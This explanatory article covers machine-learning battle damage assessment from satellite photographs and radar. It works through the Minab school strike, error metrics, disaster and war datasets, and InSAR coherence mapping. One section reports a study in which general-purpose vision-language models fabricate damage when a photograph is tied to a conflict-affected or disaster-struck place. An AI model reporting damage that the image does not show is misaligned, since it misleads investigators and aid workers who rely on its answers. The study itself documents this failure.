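# Machine learning battle damage assessment and its role in wartime accountability

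## What battle damage assessment is and who does it

Battle damage assessment (BDA) is the military process of judging what an attack did to its target. Commanders use it to learn whether a strike worked and whether to order another. For most of its history, people did this by eye from photographs. Machine learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from labelled examples, now do part of the work by comparing satellite images from before and after an attack and marking the buildings that look different. United Nations mapping teams, journalists, human rights groups and university laboratories also use such tools to assess war damage, some of them to find out who broke the laws of war.

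On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Frankel (2026) wrote for the Associated Press, in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, that it was the deadliest reported strike of the war and that the full story was still unknown. A strike like this raises the questions of whether the weapons hit what the planners aimed at, whether the target can still function, what else the weapons hit, and whom they killed or injured.

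Outsiders made the quickest progress on where the weapons had landed. Human Rights Watch (2026) found at least eight detonation points in a 4 March satellite image from the American firm Planet Labs. The damage at five of them was consistent with a munition that came through the roof before exploding. Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) marks the impact sites, including the school. NPR also used Planet's images, and concluded in *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) that the school was probably one of several buildings hit in a precision airstrike on the Revolutionary Guard naval compound next door, less than 100 yards away. Three outside specialists agreed with NPR's reading of the additional strike points. One, Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College, told NPR that he saw "very precise targeting", with almost every building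 in the compound hit.

That precision makes a stray missile a poor explanation for the strike on the school. NPR suggested that the planners had worked from outdated information. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* also found signs of outdated information, and reported that investigators at the US Defense Department thought American forces were likely responsible. Reuters counted the school and at least six other buildings hit, while Human Rights Watch counted eight detonation points. The two figures do not conflict, since one building can be hit twice.

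The photographs were much less useful for the other questions. A hole in a roof is weak evidence about whether a naval headquarters has stopped working, and satellite images don't show how many people died. Iranian state media reported 165 dead, Iranian officials later said 175, and a later count found 156, of whom 120 were schoolchildren.

### The steps of an assessment

US doctrine treats BDA as part of combat assessment, the last of six phases in the cycle that joint US forces follow to choose and attack targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) renamed this phase from "assessment" to "combat assessment" when they revised their targeting manual. The method comes from a separate instruction, CJCSI 3162. American analysts still learn this method, and the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course built around it.

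Analysts do BDA in three phases. First, they assess physical damage by comparing the target before and after the strike, assigning a damage level and recording how confident they are in it. Next, they assess functional damage, meaning what the target can no longer do. Last, they estimate the damage to the target system, the wider network to which the target belongs.

Each phase of assessment depends less than the one before on what a camera can see from above. At a power station, a photograph of a collapsed turbine hall is good evidence of physical damage. Functional assessment covers whether the station still generates electricity, and an analyst may learn more about that from the lights of a nearby town or an intercepted phone call than from any picture of the hall. System assessment covers wider effects, such as whether the air-defence radars that drew on the station have stopped working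 or switched to generators.

Combat assessment has three other components. A munitions effectiveness assessment covers whether the weapon landed where it should, went off as intended and did the damage that planners had calculated. A collateral damage assessment covers harm to people and property outside the target. The re-attack recommendation is advice on whether to strike the target again. The Joint Targeting School's course covers collateral damage, re-attack and the military's work on reducing civilian harm in a single one-hour lecture. It spends an hour on physical damage and half an hour on functional damage. Students get most of their practice in exercises on bunkers, buildings, power stations, fuel depots, bridges or airfields, and radars, where they add a collateral damage assessment if the scenario requires one. No lesson title or objective mentions machine learning, but that is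 not evidence of what units use in the field.

BDA measures the result of a strike against the target list and takes the list as given, so it can miss an error in a case like Minab. Suppose American planners had listed the school as a building of the naval base, as the reports of outdated data imply. An analyst in the physical phase would then have found that the missile hit its target accurately and damaged it badly, which counts as success. The strike would have been identified as civilian harm only if somebody in the process knew that the building was a school. Reuters found that this was not hard to find out, because the school had kept up a website for years, with dozens of photographs of its pupils.

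Other armed forces do not necessarily work this way, and even close allies differ over targeting. When NATO (2016) issued its targeting doctrine, the United States recorded reservations. It did not accept, for instance, a paragraph requiring that every target offer a definite military advantage and that planners choose, among targets of similar value, the one with the least risk of collateral damage. Although this dispute concerns target selection rather than BDA, it is a reason to be careful with another country's damage reports, since that country may define targets and collateral damage differently.

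Militaries have long found it difficult to judge from pictures whether a damaged target still works. In the First World War, officers questioned returning aircrews and examined the few photographs they had. By the Second World War, armed forces on several fronts used photographic reconnaissance widely, and in Vietnam American ground troops inspected bombed sites where they could reach them. Operations researchers were publishing statistical models for bomb damage by 1967. In the 1991 Gulf War, analysts misread the footage from aircraft cameras and could not reliably tell commanders whether a damaged target was still a threat. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a British, American and Australian team assessed almost 400 sites across the country to see how well the weapons had worked. Attackers can rarely do this because it requires control of the ground.

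### Who does the assessing

Militaries have the most evidence for assessing strike damage. A drone can circle a target and film it before, during and after the strike. Aircraft and some weapons also carry cameras, and signals units can listen for whether a headquarters has stopped transmitting. The Joint Targeting School teaches how seven intelligence disciplines can contribute to an assessment, and it admits only students with a Secret clearance. Governments classify most of this evidence, so an outsider who doubts a military's account of a strike usually cannot check the account against it.

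United Nations and humanitarian mappers count and locate the homes, schools and clinics an area has lost so that agencies can plan shelter, repairs and funding. The best known of these groups is UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre. The mappers work mainly from high-resolution photographs that commercial firms sell or donate. They seldom need to know which side fired, and could rarely tell from a picture of a ruined house.

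Open-source investigators and academics use evidence that is public or that they can afford to buy. They include Human Rights Watch, NPR, Reuters, and two of the specialists NPR consulted, Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Oregon State University. They buy photographs, download free radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, use NASA's public data on fires, and collect videos and web pages. Having no inside information about the attack is a serious handicap, but they do use evidence that a targeting cell may never look at, such as a school's website.

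An intelligence agency and a UN office can use damage assessment programs with a common origin, though they may run them on very different images. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, ran the xView2 Challenge, a competition for programs that find buildings in satellite images and grade the damage to them. *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022) lists users of the resulting programs, including the civilian Federal Emergency Management Agency, the UN's satellite analysis office, UNOSAT, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces imagery intelligence for the US military. The competition's dataset, xBD, covers seven kinds of disaster, including floods, wildfires and earthquakes, but not war.

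For a Pentagon-sponsored research service, Knight answered a question from someone who wanted to automate the physical assessment of buildings. She found that most of the published work dealt with natural disasters. Records of destruction in war came from eyewitnesses or from people searching images by hand, so they were scarce, incomplete and possibly biased.

Machine learning programs that detect building damage in images belong to the physical phase of military battle damage assessment (BDA). Confusingly, remote sensing researchers also use "BDA" for "building damage assessment". A clearer name for that narrower job is damage mapping, which means marking the damaged buildings in an area, from images, for any user. A damage map doesn't show whether a building was a target or what it was used for.

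### What satellites record

An optical satellite records sunlight reflected from the ground, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Its images look like ordinary aerial photographs. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, which it can do at night and through cloud. Radar images are hard to interpret without training. Analysts infer damage from changes in the strength of the echo, known as backscatter, or in coherence, a measure of how similar two radar images of the same place are.

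Resolution is the size of the smallest detail an image can capture, though people often use the word loosely for the width of ground one pixel covers. The photographs in xBD have a resolution of 0.3 metres, so a house 10 metres square fills about 1,100 pixels and a metre-wide hole in its roof is about three pixels across. At 3 metres per pixel, the house fills about 11 pixels and the hole is too small to see. Open damage maps mostly use Sentinel-1 radar images on a grid of about 10 metres, where the house fills a single pixel, or parts of several if it crosses the grid lines. A collapse can still change that pixel's radar echo, but a missile that goes through the roof and leaves the walls standing may not.

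Revisit time is the interval between a satellite's chances to image the same place. One Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, and a pair repeats it every six. Commercial firms with larger fleets can photograph a town daily or more often if the sky is clear, but they take the sharpest pictures only when a customer orders them. Sentinel-1 takes its free radar images on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone has asked, so an investigator usually has a "before" image even of a place that nobody was watching.

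The time between a strike and an image limits what the image can prove. Human Rights Watch's image of Minab dates from 4 March, four days after the attack, when rescuers and residents had already searched through the rubble. Accounts of the day describe two strikes, at about 11:20 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., but the image can show only their combined damage. An investigator needs witnesses or video to tell the strikes apart or to time either one.

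### Counting the mistakes

Every method of damage mapping makes mistakes, and researchers describe them with a few standard measures. Suppose someone has visited all 100 buildings in a town and found that 20 are damaged. A program that analyzes satellite images flags 24 buildings as damaged.

| | Damaged | Undamaged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
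| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are damaged, 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of damaged buildings that the program flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of undamaged buildings that it wrongly flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all buildings in the town that are damaged, 20 of 100, or 20%.

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because the eight intact buildings wrongly marked as damaged lower the first and raise the second. A family whose house is intact would care about the false-alarm rate, which is the 10% chance that the program marks such a house as damaged. A lawyer using the program's list would care about precision, the share of its entries that are correct, which is two thirds.

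Most programs give each building a score rather than a yes or no, and the user picks a threshold above which a building counts as damaged. In this town, a higher threshold might reduce the number of flagged buildings to 14, of which 12 are actually damaged. Precision would rise to 86% and recall would fall to 60%. An aid agency worried about overlooking people might set the threshold low, while an investigator who plans to name a particular house in public would want it high.

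The base rate depends on the town, and no program setting can change it. Suppose the same program, at its original threshold, is used in a town where only 5 buildings in 100 are damaged. If its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it will flag 4 of the 5 damaged buildings and about 10 of the 95 undamaged ones, so fewer than one flag in three will be right. Knight had this problem in mind when she described the classifier that the Pentagon would find valuable. Her first requirement was a low rate of false positives in "unbalanced samples", meaning places where most of the buildings are still standing.

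## Detecting damage in satellite photographs

A program that finds damage in satellite photographs usually works in four steps. It lines up a photograph from before the attack with one from after it, outlines the buildings, compares the two pictures of each building, and gives each building a damage class. An error in an early step carries through to the later ones, so if the program draws a house's outline over the neighbouring roof, it will assess the wrong house.

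### From two photographs to a damage class

Two photographs of the same town rarely line up exactly. The satellite passes at a different angle and the sun is at a different height, so a roof can appear a few metres from its earlier position even if the building hasn't moved. To correct this, Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019), in *xBD*, measured the gap between the building outlines and the buildings in randomly chosen parts of the later images, took the average for each disaster, and shifted all its later images by that distance. A single shift cannot correct every mismatch, because in a photograph taken at a slant, the top of a tower appears much further from its base than a bungalow's roof does. Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, corrected for some of the remaining mismatch by thickening every outline slightly, which raised their score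 by about one point out of 100.

Building outlines, or footprints, normally come from the earlier photograph, because a collapsed building may have no recognisable shape. Some programs draw them with a separate network that marks every pixel as building or not building. The network that Gupta and colleagues published as a starting point was mediocre. The area that both it and human annotators marked as building was 66% of the area that either marked. Other programs, such as the one by Risso and colleagues, take ready-made footprints from OpenStreetMap, a world map drawn by volunteers. If a house is missing from the footprints, the results omit it even if it was destroyed.

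Many programs compare the two photographs using a neural network with two branches, one for each photograph. Each branch passes its photograph through layers of small filters and turns it into a grid of numbers, called features, that record patterns such as a straight roof edge or the rough texture of rubble. Training sets the numbers inside the filters, called weights. The two branches share their weights, so an unchanged roof produces nearly the same features in both. The network can then subtract one set of features from the other, and large differences remain where the ground has changed. If the branches had different weights, a difference might come from the branches and not from the building.

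Knight describes a Google team's test of four designs on the 2010 Haiti earthquake. One stacked the two photographs into a single image and compared their pixels directly, so a slight misalignment or a change in brightness could look like damage. Another used only the later photograph, which avoids that problem but loses the evidence of how the building looked before. Both two-branch designs did better, and the best, which subtracted one photograph's features from the other's, scored 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every damaged building ranks above every undamaged one.

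Many networks then produce a map in which every pixel has a probability for each damage class. The program averages these probabilities over the building's footprint and gives the building the most probable class. Averaging can hide a small hole. In a photograph with half-metre pixels, a house 10 metres square fills 400 pixels, and a hole two metres across fills 16 of them, or 4%. If the network responds only to the hole, the program will classify the house as intact. Training partly counteracts this, because the standard dataset gives each building a single class even if only part of it is damaged.

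### What disaster data teach a network

xBD, a dataset that Gupta and colleagues built for the Pentagon's xView2 Challenge, covers 19 natural disasters between 2011 and 2019. Annotators graded the buildings' damage on a four-step scale that the team drew up with American disaster agencies. The paper's total of 850,736 building annotations is exactly twice the sum of its class counts, probably because it includes each building once in the image from before the disaster and once in the image from after.

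| Class | What the annotators looked for |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burning or harm to the structure |
| Minor damage | Missing roof parts, visible cracks, partial burning, or water or lava close by |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or the roof, lava reaching the building, or water or mud all around it |
| Destroyed | Complete collapse, scorching, water or mud covering the building, or no building left |

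About three quarters of the buildings had no damage, so a program that called every building intact would be right about 75% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either one is low. In the previous section's imaginary town, precision was 67% and recall was 80%, which gives an F1 of 73%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the separate classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

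Gupta and colleagues' first network correctly identified fewer than 1% of the buildings with major damage, and often classified them as having minor damage. They expected most models to confuse the two classes because the visible differences are tiny. Models have improved a great deal since. Guo, Wan and colleagues gave nine of them the same building footprints and found macro-F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.82 (*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, 2026).

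Those scores don't carry over to a war. According to *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024), the test images come from disasters that are also in the training images, so a program gets credit for recognising damage from a hurricane it has already trained on. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) still lists performance on new events and regions as an unsolved difficulty. The classes also fit war badly, since all four descriptions in the table mention water and none mentions a shell hole or blast damage.

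Isolated damage is a further problem. A storm or wildfire usually damages whole streets, so the state of the neighbouring houses is a good guide to the state of any one house. A missile can destroy one building and leave the rest of the street standing. Guo and colleagues looked at damaged buildings in xBD with few damaged neighbours within about 30 metres, and each of the nine programs missed between a third and a half of them.

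Guo and colleagues tested whether such buildings are simply harder to judge, using seven of the programs and leaving out the flood images. Much of the programs' apparent skill at judging a building turned out to come from judging the street around it. The researchers cut damaged buildings out of ruined streets and pasted them, with every pixel unchanged, among intact houses, and the programs still flagged only 11% to 23% of them. The programs classed intact houses pasted among ruins as damaged 73% to 87% of the time. When the researchers removed the house and left empty ground between the ruins, the programs still gave a damage class to more than half of the empty spots.

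Guo and colleagues then added two small networks to each program. One receives only the building and a thin rim around it, and the other was trained on buildings with swapped surroundings. This removed 8% to 18% of the errors on buildings that differ from their neighbours. The tests used natural disasters, so the size of the effect in a war is unknown, but a precision strike on one house in an intact street is the kind of case these programs handle worst.

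The obvious remedy is to train on war damage, but photographs of it are scarce. Commercial firms often release sharp images for free after a natural disaster, but *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) explains that they typically charge for images of conflict zones.

### Syrian cities from 2011 to 2017

In *Monitoring war destruction from space using machine learning*, Mueller, Groeger and colleagues (2021) were the first to get around much of this shortage. They collected half-metre-resolution images of six Syrian cities from Google Earth, one early image of each city and 64 later ones. They cut the images into patches about 32 metres square and trained a network to compare each later patch with the early one. The results are therefore for patches of ground, not single buildings.

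Mueller and colleagues took their reference labels from UNOSAT analysts, who had marked destroyed buildings by eye on no more than four dates per city. A patch counted as destroyed if it contained at least one mark. The researchers ignored the analysts' categories of moderate and severe damage because that damage was not always clearly visible in the images.

Four assessment dates are far too few to train a network, so the labels were extended to images taken on other dates. A place that analysts marked as destroyed in 2014 counted as destroyed in every later image, and a place still standing in 2016 counted as standing in every earlier one. If a building fell between two assessments, the images from that interval got no label. This produced almost 2.3 million labelled patches, of which about 51,000 showed destruction. It also gave the network images of the same streets in different seasons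 and at different sun angles, changes it has to learn to ignore.

The method assumes that nobody rebuilds destroyed buildings. Mueller and colleagues found that reconstruction was largely absent in these areas between 2013 and 2017, but they describe their assumptions as strong. In a city where owners rebuilt quickly, the same procedure would train a network to label new houses as destroyed.

They then added a second program, a random forest, which combines the answers of many simple decision trees. For each patch, it uses the network's scores for that patch, for the patches around it, and for the same patch in the two images before and the two after. Ruins remain from one image to the next while shadows and snow disappear, so using several images filters out many false alarms. An analyst assessing last night's strike cannot get the full benefit, because the later images don't exist yet.

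Mueller and colleagues tested the system on the 30% of patches kept out of training. They report average precision, the precision averaged over all possible thresholds. In a test with equal numbers of destroyed and other patches, the network alone scored 0.86. It scored only 0.24 with the real proportions, in which about one patch in 44 was destroyed. Adding the neighbouring patches raised this to 0.29, and adding the earlier and later images raised it to 0.43.

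| City | Share of patches destroyed | Average precision, network alone | Average precision after smoothing over place and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 1.8% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Daraa | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Deir ez-Zor | 2.9% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Hama | 3.7% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Homs | 8.3% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Raqqa | 2.0% | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Mueller and colleagues attribute the differences in scores between cities largely to the share of destroyed patches. That can't be the whole explanation, because Homs had more than twice Hama's share and scored lower. Homs had only five later images, two of them labeled, which may have lowered its score.

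All the test patches came from the six cities that supplied the training patches, so the test results don't show how well the system would work in other cities. Mueller and colleagues also checked it against two kinds of outside evidence. In Ramouse, a district of Aleppo that UNOSAT had not assessed, the damage scores rose sharply between June and September 2016, and the photographs show that heavy attacks destroyed buildings there between those dates. They also matched the results with 731 reported bombings across Syria. After a reported bombing, a patch's damage score rose by 37% of the average, though the average was very low.

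They estimated that labelling the whole set of images by hand would cost about $200,000. They still recommended that people check what the program finds, because too many of its flags are wrong where less than about 1% of a city is destroyed.

### Training on the war itself

Risso and colleagues measured how much performance a network trained on disasters loses when it is used in a war, and how much of that loss local training recovers. They took four networks from the winning entry in the xView2 Challenge, already trained on xBD, and ran them on half-metre photographs of Mariupol from July 2021 and August 2022. The study area was the worst-hit 16 square kilometres of the city, with 6,310 buildings labelled by either UNOSAT or civil engineers. They first tested the networks without further training. Then they trained them on three quarters of the area and tested them on the remaining quarter,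 repeating this until they had tested on every quarter.

With three classes (no damage, moderate damage, and severe damage or destruction), the networks reached F1 scores between 38% and 47% without local training. After local training, the smallest network scored highest, rising from 38% to 59%. About two thirds of that gain came from moderate damage, where its score rose from 31% to 72%. War and weather differ most in the partial damage they cause, since a flood and an artillery shell can both level a house but damage it in different ways. The largest network got slightly worse with local training, probably because 6,310 buildings were too few for its size. When the task was only to tell damaged buildings from undamaged ones, the best single network scored 60% without local training and 69% with it.

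Risso and colleagues also trained the smallest network on Mariupol alone, without xBD's disaster images, and it reached 56%, only three points less than with them. For this city at least, a few thousand local labels helped more than several hundred thousand from elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone who needs a map in the first week of a war, before local labels exist.

The difference between the 59% for Mariupol and the 0.80 on xBD does not measure how much harder war damage is to detect. Risso and colleagues scored each pixel and used three classes, while Guo and colleagues scored each building and used four. Cioppa and colleagues criticize researchers for defining the task in several incompatible ways. They cite the "possibly damaged" class in European mapping guidelines, which analysts in practice use to record their doubt rather than the building's physical condition.

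*Changes in Gaza* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses less sharp images but covers more kinds of change. Its dataset has 922 pairs of images from 2023 and 2024, with pixels of 3.2 metres, labelled for six changes: building damage, new buildings, new camps, damaged farmland, damaged greenhouses and new greenhouses. The network again has two branches with shared weights, but most of it is DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that Meta had already trained on huge numbers of unlabelled satellite images. Zheng and colleagues froze DINOv3's weights and trained only small added parts, which suits a war with few labelled images.

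Averaged over the six types of change, their network had a precision of 86% and a recall of 61%. For building damage alone, the precision was 99% and the recall 75%, so nearly every pixel it marked as building damage was correct, but it missed a quarter of the damaged area. Recall was much lower for farmland damage (29%) and new camps (44%). Replacing the general-purpose model with an older kind of network lowered the overall F1 score from 69% to about 44%.

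The networks would probably score lower in a new place. Zheng and colleagues divided the image pairs at random, so training and test pairs can come from the same districts. They also reported the version of each network that did best on the test images, so the test was not independent of training. The rival networks in their comparison had the same advantage, so the ranking is more believable than the scores. Guo and colleagues found a smaller benefit from DINOv3 on xBD. When they rebuilt their two added networks on DINOv3, the average score on buildings that differ from their neighbours rose from 0.69 to 0.70.

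Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart (2025), in *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, used no war labels in training. Their network learned to compress a small tile of a satellite image into 128 numbers and rebuild the tile from them. It trained on images of floods, burn scars and other disasters, none chosen for Sudan. Atwal and colleagues then compressed tiles from before and after five attacks in Sudan in 2024, using Planet images with 3-metre pixels, and measured the distance between the two sets of numbers. A large distance meant that the tile had probably burned.

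Precision ranged from 60% to 80% across the five sites, and recall from 64% to 83%. The network did best at the villages of Muqrin and Sarafaya, where the burn marks were clear, and worse in the crowded city of El Fasher and the village of Jaranga. False alarms came mostly from the marks of earlier fires and dark debris. The fires it missed were mostly smaller than a pixel.

Atwal and colleagues estimate that, with a cloudless sky, results could be ready 24 to 30 hours after the satellite takes the picture, including 18 to 20 hours of waiting for the image to arrive. They chose attacks that other sources had already confirmed as fires. Because the distance between two tiles measures change of any kind, the study gives little idea of how many false alarms the method would raise over a town where nobody had reported an attack.

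### Asking a general-purpose AI model

Vision-language models, the kind behind current chatbots, can answer plain-language questions about a photograph. They need no special training to assess damage, which makes them tempting for newsrooms and small aid groups. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them, including recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on pairs of images from 43 disasters. With no hint about the location, the models reported damage in 68.5% of the images that showed it and in 7.4% of those that did not.

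Chen and colleagues then added one sentence naming a place, without changing the image or the question. When the sentence named the true site of the disaster without mentioning the disaster, false alarms rose to 12.6%, and when it also gave the date, they rose to 21.6%. When it named a place with no famous disaster, false alarms fell to 2.5%, but the models also found much less of the real damage (54.5%). Supplying the earlier photograph made the bias about three times as large, although it helps a two-branch network.

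The models relied partly on memorized information. Given the place and date but no image, they predicted in 80% of their answers that a new picture would show damage.

The more worrying result for war comes from a test in which the models were not told where the photographs were taken. Chen and colleagues used 204 photographs of residential areas in 34 countries, after three experts had confirmed that none showed any building damage. They asked the models where each picture came from and, separately, whether it showed damage. For pictures from countries without a recent war, models with publicly available weights reported damage 19% of the time if they placed the scene in a conflict-affected country, and 7% of the time if they did not. Their most common wrong guess was Ukraine, even for some pictures of Canada. For pictures of undamaged streets in Khartoum, 46% of answers reported damage.

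Telling the models to rely only on the image cut the effect of the place and date from 14.5 points to 3.3, but their detection of real damage fell by 21 points. Giving them a specialised damage program's estimate helped less, and even giving them the correct share of damaged buildings left a bias of 6.6 points. Naming Gaza when asking a model to assess damage in a photograph is therefore likely to influence its answer.

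### What a view from above hides

Even perfect software would miss some damage, because the photograph doesn't show it. Satellites photograph mostly roofs. If the floors of an apartment block collapse and the roof comes down in one piece on top of them, the block can look almost intact from directly above, though its shadow is shorter. A munition that goes through the roof before exploding, as Human Rights Watch concluded happened at five points in Minab, can wreck the rooms below and leave only a small hole. Gupta and colleagues note that the condition of walls and windows, which inspectors on the ground use to grade hurricane damage, is hard to judge from space. Chen and colleagues, summing up earlier research, say that overhead images tend to underestimate structural damage.

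An image taken at an angle shows some of the walls, but only on one side, and tall buildings hide the ground behind them. A low winter sun casts long shadows across neighbouring roofs, and a network that compares a summer image with a winter one may mistake them for damage. The best protection is a series of images, which shows whether a dark shape moves as a shadow would. Neither an analyst nor a program can make that check with only one image from before and one from after.

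Once a crew has cleared the rubble, a bombed house and a house that soldiers demolished leave the same bare plot. The maps of Gaza in *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage*, which cover October 2023 to March 2024, match areas of missile strikes, artillery fire and bulldozing. They show where buildings have gone, but not which of these destroyed a particular building. The cause matters much more to a lawyer than to an agency counting lost homes.

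Rebuilding can hide damage, since a repaired roof looks like one that was never hit. Labels can also be out of date. For Mariupol, Risso and colleagues took some of their labels from UNOSAT's assessments of images from March to May 2022 but ran their networks on a photograph from August, when some of the damaged buildings may already have been cleared or repaired.

Smoke and cloud can hide damage in satellite photographs. A satellite image taken on the day of a May 2024 airstrike on the Gandahar Market in Omdurman showed a plume of smoke over the stalls. The plume helped Atwal and colleagues' network find the fire, but it also covered part of the market, where investigators documented damage to at least 31 structures. Atwal and colleagues left out attacks that had no cloud-free image within 24 hours, so their scores apply only to clear conditions. An analyst may wait days or weeks for a usable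 photograph of a cloudy city. Gupta and colleagues report that disaster analysts sometimes use radar images when there is haze, although these are less sharp.

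## Detecting damage with radar

A radar satellite sends its pulses down at a slant, so they strike walls as well as roofs. A wall and the street form a corner, and a pulse that bounces off both returns towards the satellite. This double bounce gives a standing building a strong echo. The echo also stays steady from one satellite pass to the next, because the building does not move. When the building collapses, the corner disappears and the rubble scatters the pulse in many directions, so less of it usually returns.

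Destruction can also make a building's radar echo stronger. Ballinger (2024), in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, describes a warehouse whose flat roof reflects the pulse away from the satellite until an explosion breaks it into rough pieces, which reflect more of the pulse back. Dietrich and colleagues at ETH Zurich, in *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine*, show places where the echo got stronger, got weaker or hardly changed after destruction. At one of them, the change depended on the satellite's flight direction. A program that flagged only weaker echoes would therefore miss many destroyed buildings.

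To detect damage with radar, researchers either measure coherence, which uses more of the information in the echo, or compare backscatter across many images from before and after an attack. Radar maps made in these ways covered Iran and Lebanon in 2026, when sharp photographs were hard to get.

### Coherence

Each pixel in a radar image records the strength of the echo and its phase, the point the returning wave had reached in its cycle. Sentinel-1's waves are 5.6 centimetres long and travel to the ground and back, so a wall that shifts one centimetre towards the satellite changes the phase by about a third of a cycle. A pixel covers many surfaces, and its phase combines all their echoes. The combined phase looks arbitrary but is nearly the same on the next pass if nothing in the pixel has moved.

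Coherence measures how well a small window of neighbouring pixels matches between two images. Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, use the standard definition:

γ = |Σ S₁(i) · S₂∗(i)| ÷ √( Σ|S₁(i)|² · Σ|S₂(i)|² )

Here γ (gamma) is the coherence, S₁(i) and S₂(i) are the values of pixel i in the earlier and later images, and the sums run over the pixels in the window. Each value is a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow whose length is the strength of the echo and whose direction is its phase. The star reverses the angle of the second arrow, so multiplying the two gives an arrow whose direction is the phase change. The top of the fraction is the length of the sum of these arrows. The bottom divides out the strength of the echoes, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

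Suppose a window has four pixels with equally strong echoes. If the phase of all four changes by 30 degrees, the coherence is 1. Moist air or a small difference in the satellite's position can cause a uniform change like this, so it isn't a sign of damage. If two pixels stay the same and two change by 90 degrees, the coherence is 0.71. If the four changes are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, they cancel out and the coherence is 0.

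Coherence also falls for reasons unrelated to war, such as plant growth, ploughing and wet soil. Water loses its coherence in less than a second, according to *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021), while stable concrete structures keep theirs.

The window also reduces detail, because each coherence value combines several radar pixels. *‘Nowhere and no one is safe’*, a study of damage to Gaza's civilian infrastructure in the first weeks of the war, used a 40-metre grid for coherence and a 10-metre grid for backscatter. Ballinger found that 98% of the buildings in a large test dataset were smaller than one 40-metre pixel.

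Coherent change detection maps damage by finding places where coherence has dropped by an unusual amount. If a strike hits a town on 20 September, an analyst might compare Sentinel-1 images from 1, 13 and 25 September. For the pixel that contains an apartment block, coherence is 0.70 between the first two images, both taken before the strike, and 0.30 between the second and third, which span it. Many earlier pairs of images show that this pixel's coherence normally varies by about 0.05. The drop of 0.40 is eight times as large, so the analyst marks the pixel as probably damaged. In an orchard outside the town, coherence might fall from 0.45 to 0.30 over the same dates, but that drop is unremarkable if the orchard's coherence normally varies by 0.12.

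Detecting the damage depends on comparing the right images. Undisturbed rubble has a stable pattern of its own, so the coherence between 25 September and 7 October might climb back to 0.60. Someone with only that pair would see no sign of damage to the apartment block.

### Conflict Ecology's maps of Ukraine and Gaza

Jamon Van Den Hoek, one of the specialists NPR consulted about Minab, directs the research group Conflict Ecology. Sharp (2026), in *Mapping Destruction*, credits the group with informing public understanding of the destruction in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. Van Den Hoek and Corey Scher used coherence to map damage across all of Ukraine and found about two thirds of it within 10 kilometres of the front line, according to *Tracking Recent Conflict in Gaza, Ukraine, and Uganda using Satellites*, from the University of Texas's Bureau of Economic Geology. Those results were delayed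 by about three months, which was too slow for aid agencies and reporters working on Gaza.

*Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War* (Scher and Van Den Hoek, 2025) describes a method that can produce an estimate within hours of receiving an image. InSAR (interferometric SAR) compares the phase of two radar images. Scher and Van Den Hoek paired each of 61 images from the first year of the war with up to 25 pre-war images, then averaged the coherence of those pairs for every 40-metre pixel. Because every pair includes a pre-war image, rubble that lies still cannot regain its coherence.

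For a fair comparison, they matched each wartime image with one from about a year earlier, when the season was the same and the satellite was in nearly the same position, and paired the earlier image with pre-war images in the same way. These earlier pairs gave each pixel a normal average and a standard deviation, which measures how much it usually varies. A pixel counts as damaged if its wartime average is below the normal one by more than a fixed minimum and by more than two standard deviations. For the finished maps, the drop must also appear again within the following month.

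Finally, they marked a building as damaged if damaged pixels covered at least 99% of its footprint. A 40-metre pixel covers 1,600 square metres, ten times the area of the average building in their data, so one flagged pixel can mark several houses as damaged even if a bomb hit only one of them. Scher and Van Den Hoek argue that pixels of this size suit the damage done by a Mark 82 bomb, one of the most common in Gaza, which can collapse most buildings within 31 metres. The argument is much weaker for a small missile that wrecks one apartment.

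The paper's summary reports that the method detected 92.5% of the UN's damage labels, but according to the paper's results, that figure is the overall agreement, which also includes correct "undamaged" answers. The method detected 86.2% of UNOSAT's damaged locations in the areas where it can work, and 74.8% of all of them. Its false-alarm rate was 1.2%, so it got 98.8% of the undamaged cases right. The 92.5% is the average of 86.2% and 98.8%.

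Scher and Van Den Hoek measured false alarms by running the method on a period before the war, when any damage it flagged had to be a mistake. This is a sensible way to check for errors caused by weather, seasons and construction. But it can't show how often the method flags intact houses next to bombed ones, which are the most likely false alarms in a war because the pixels are so large.

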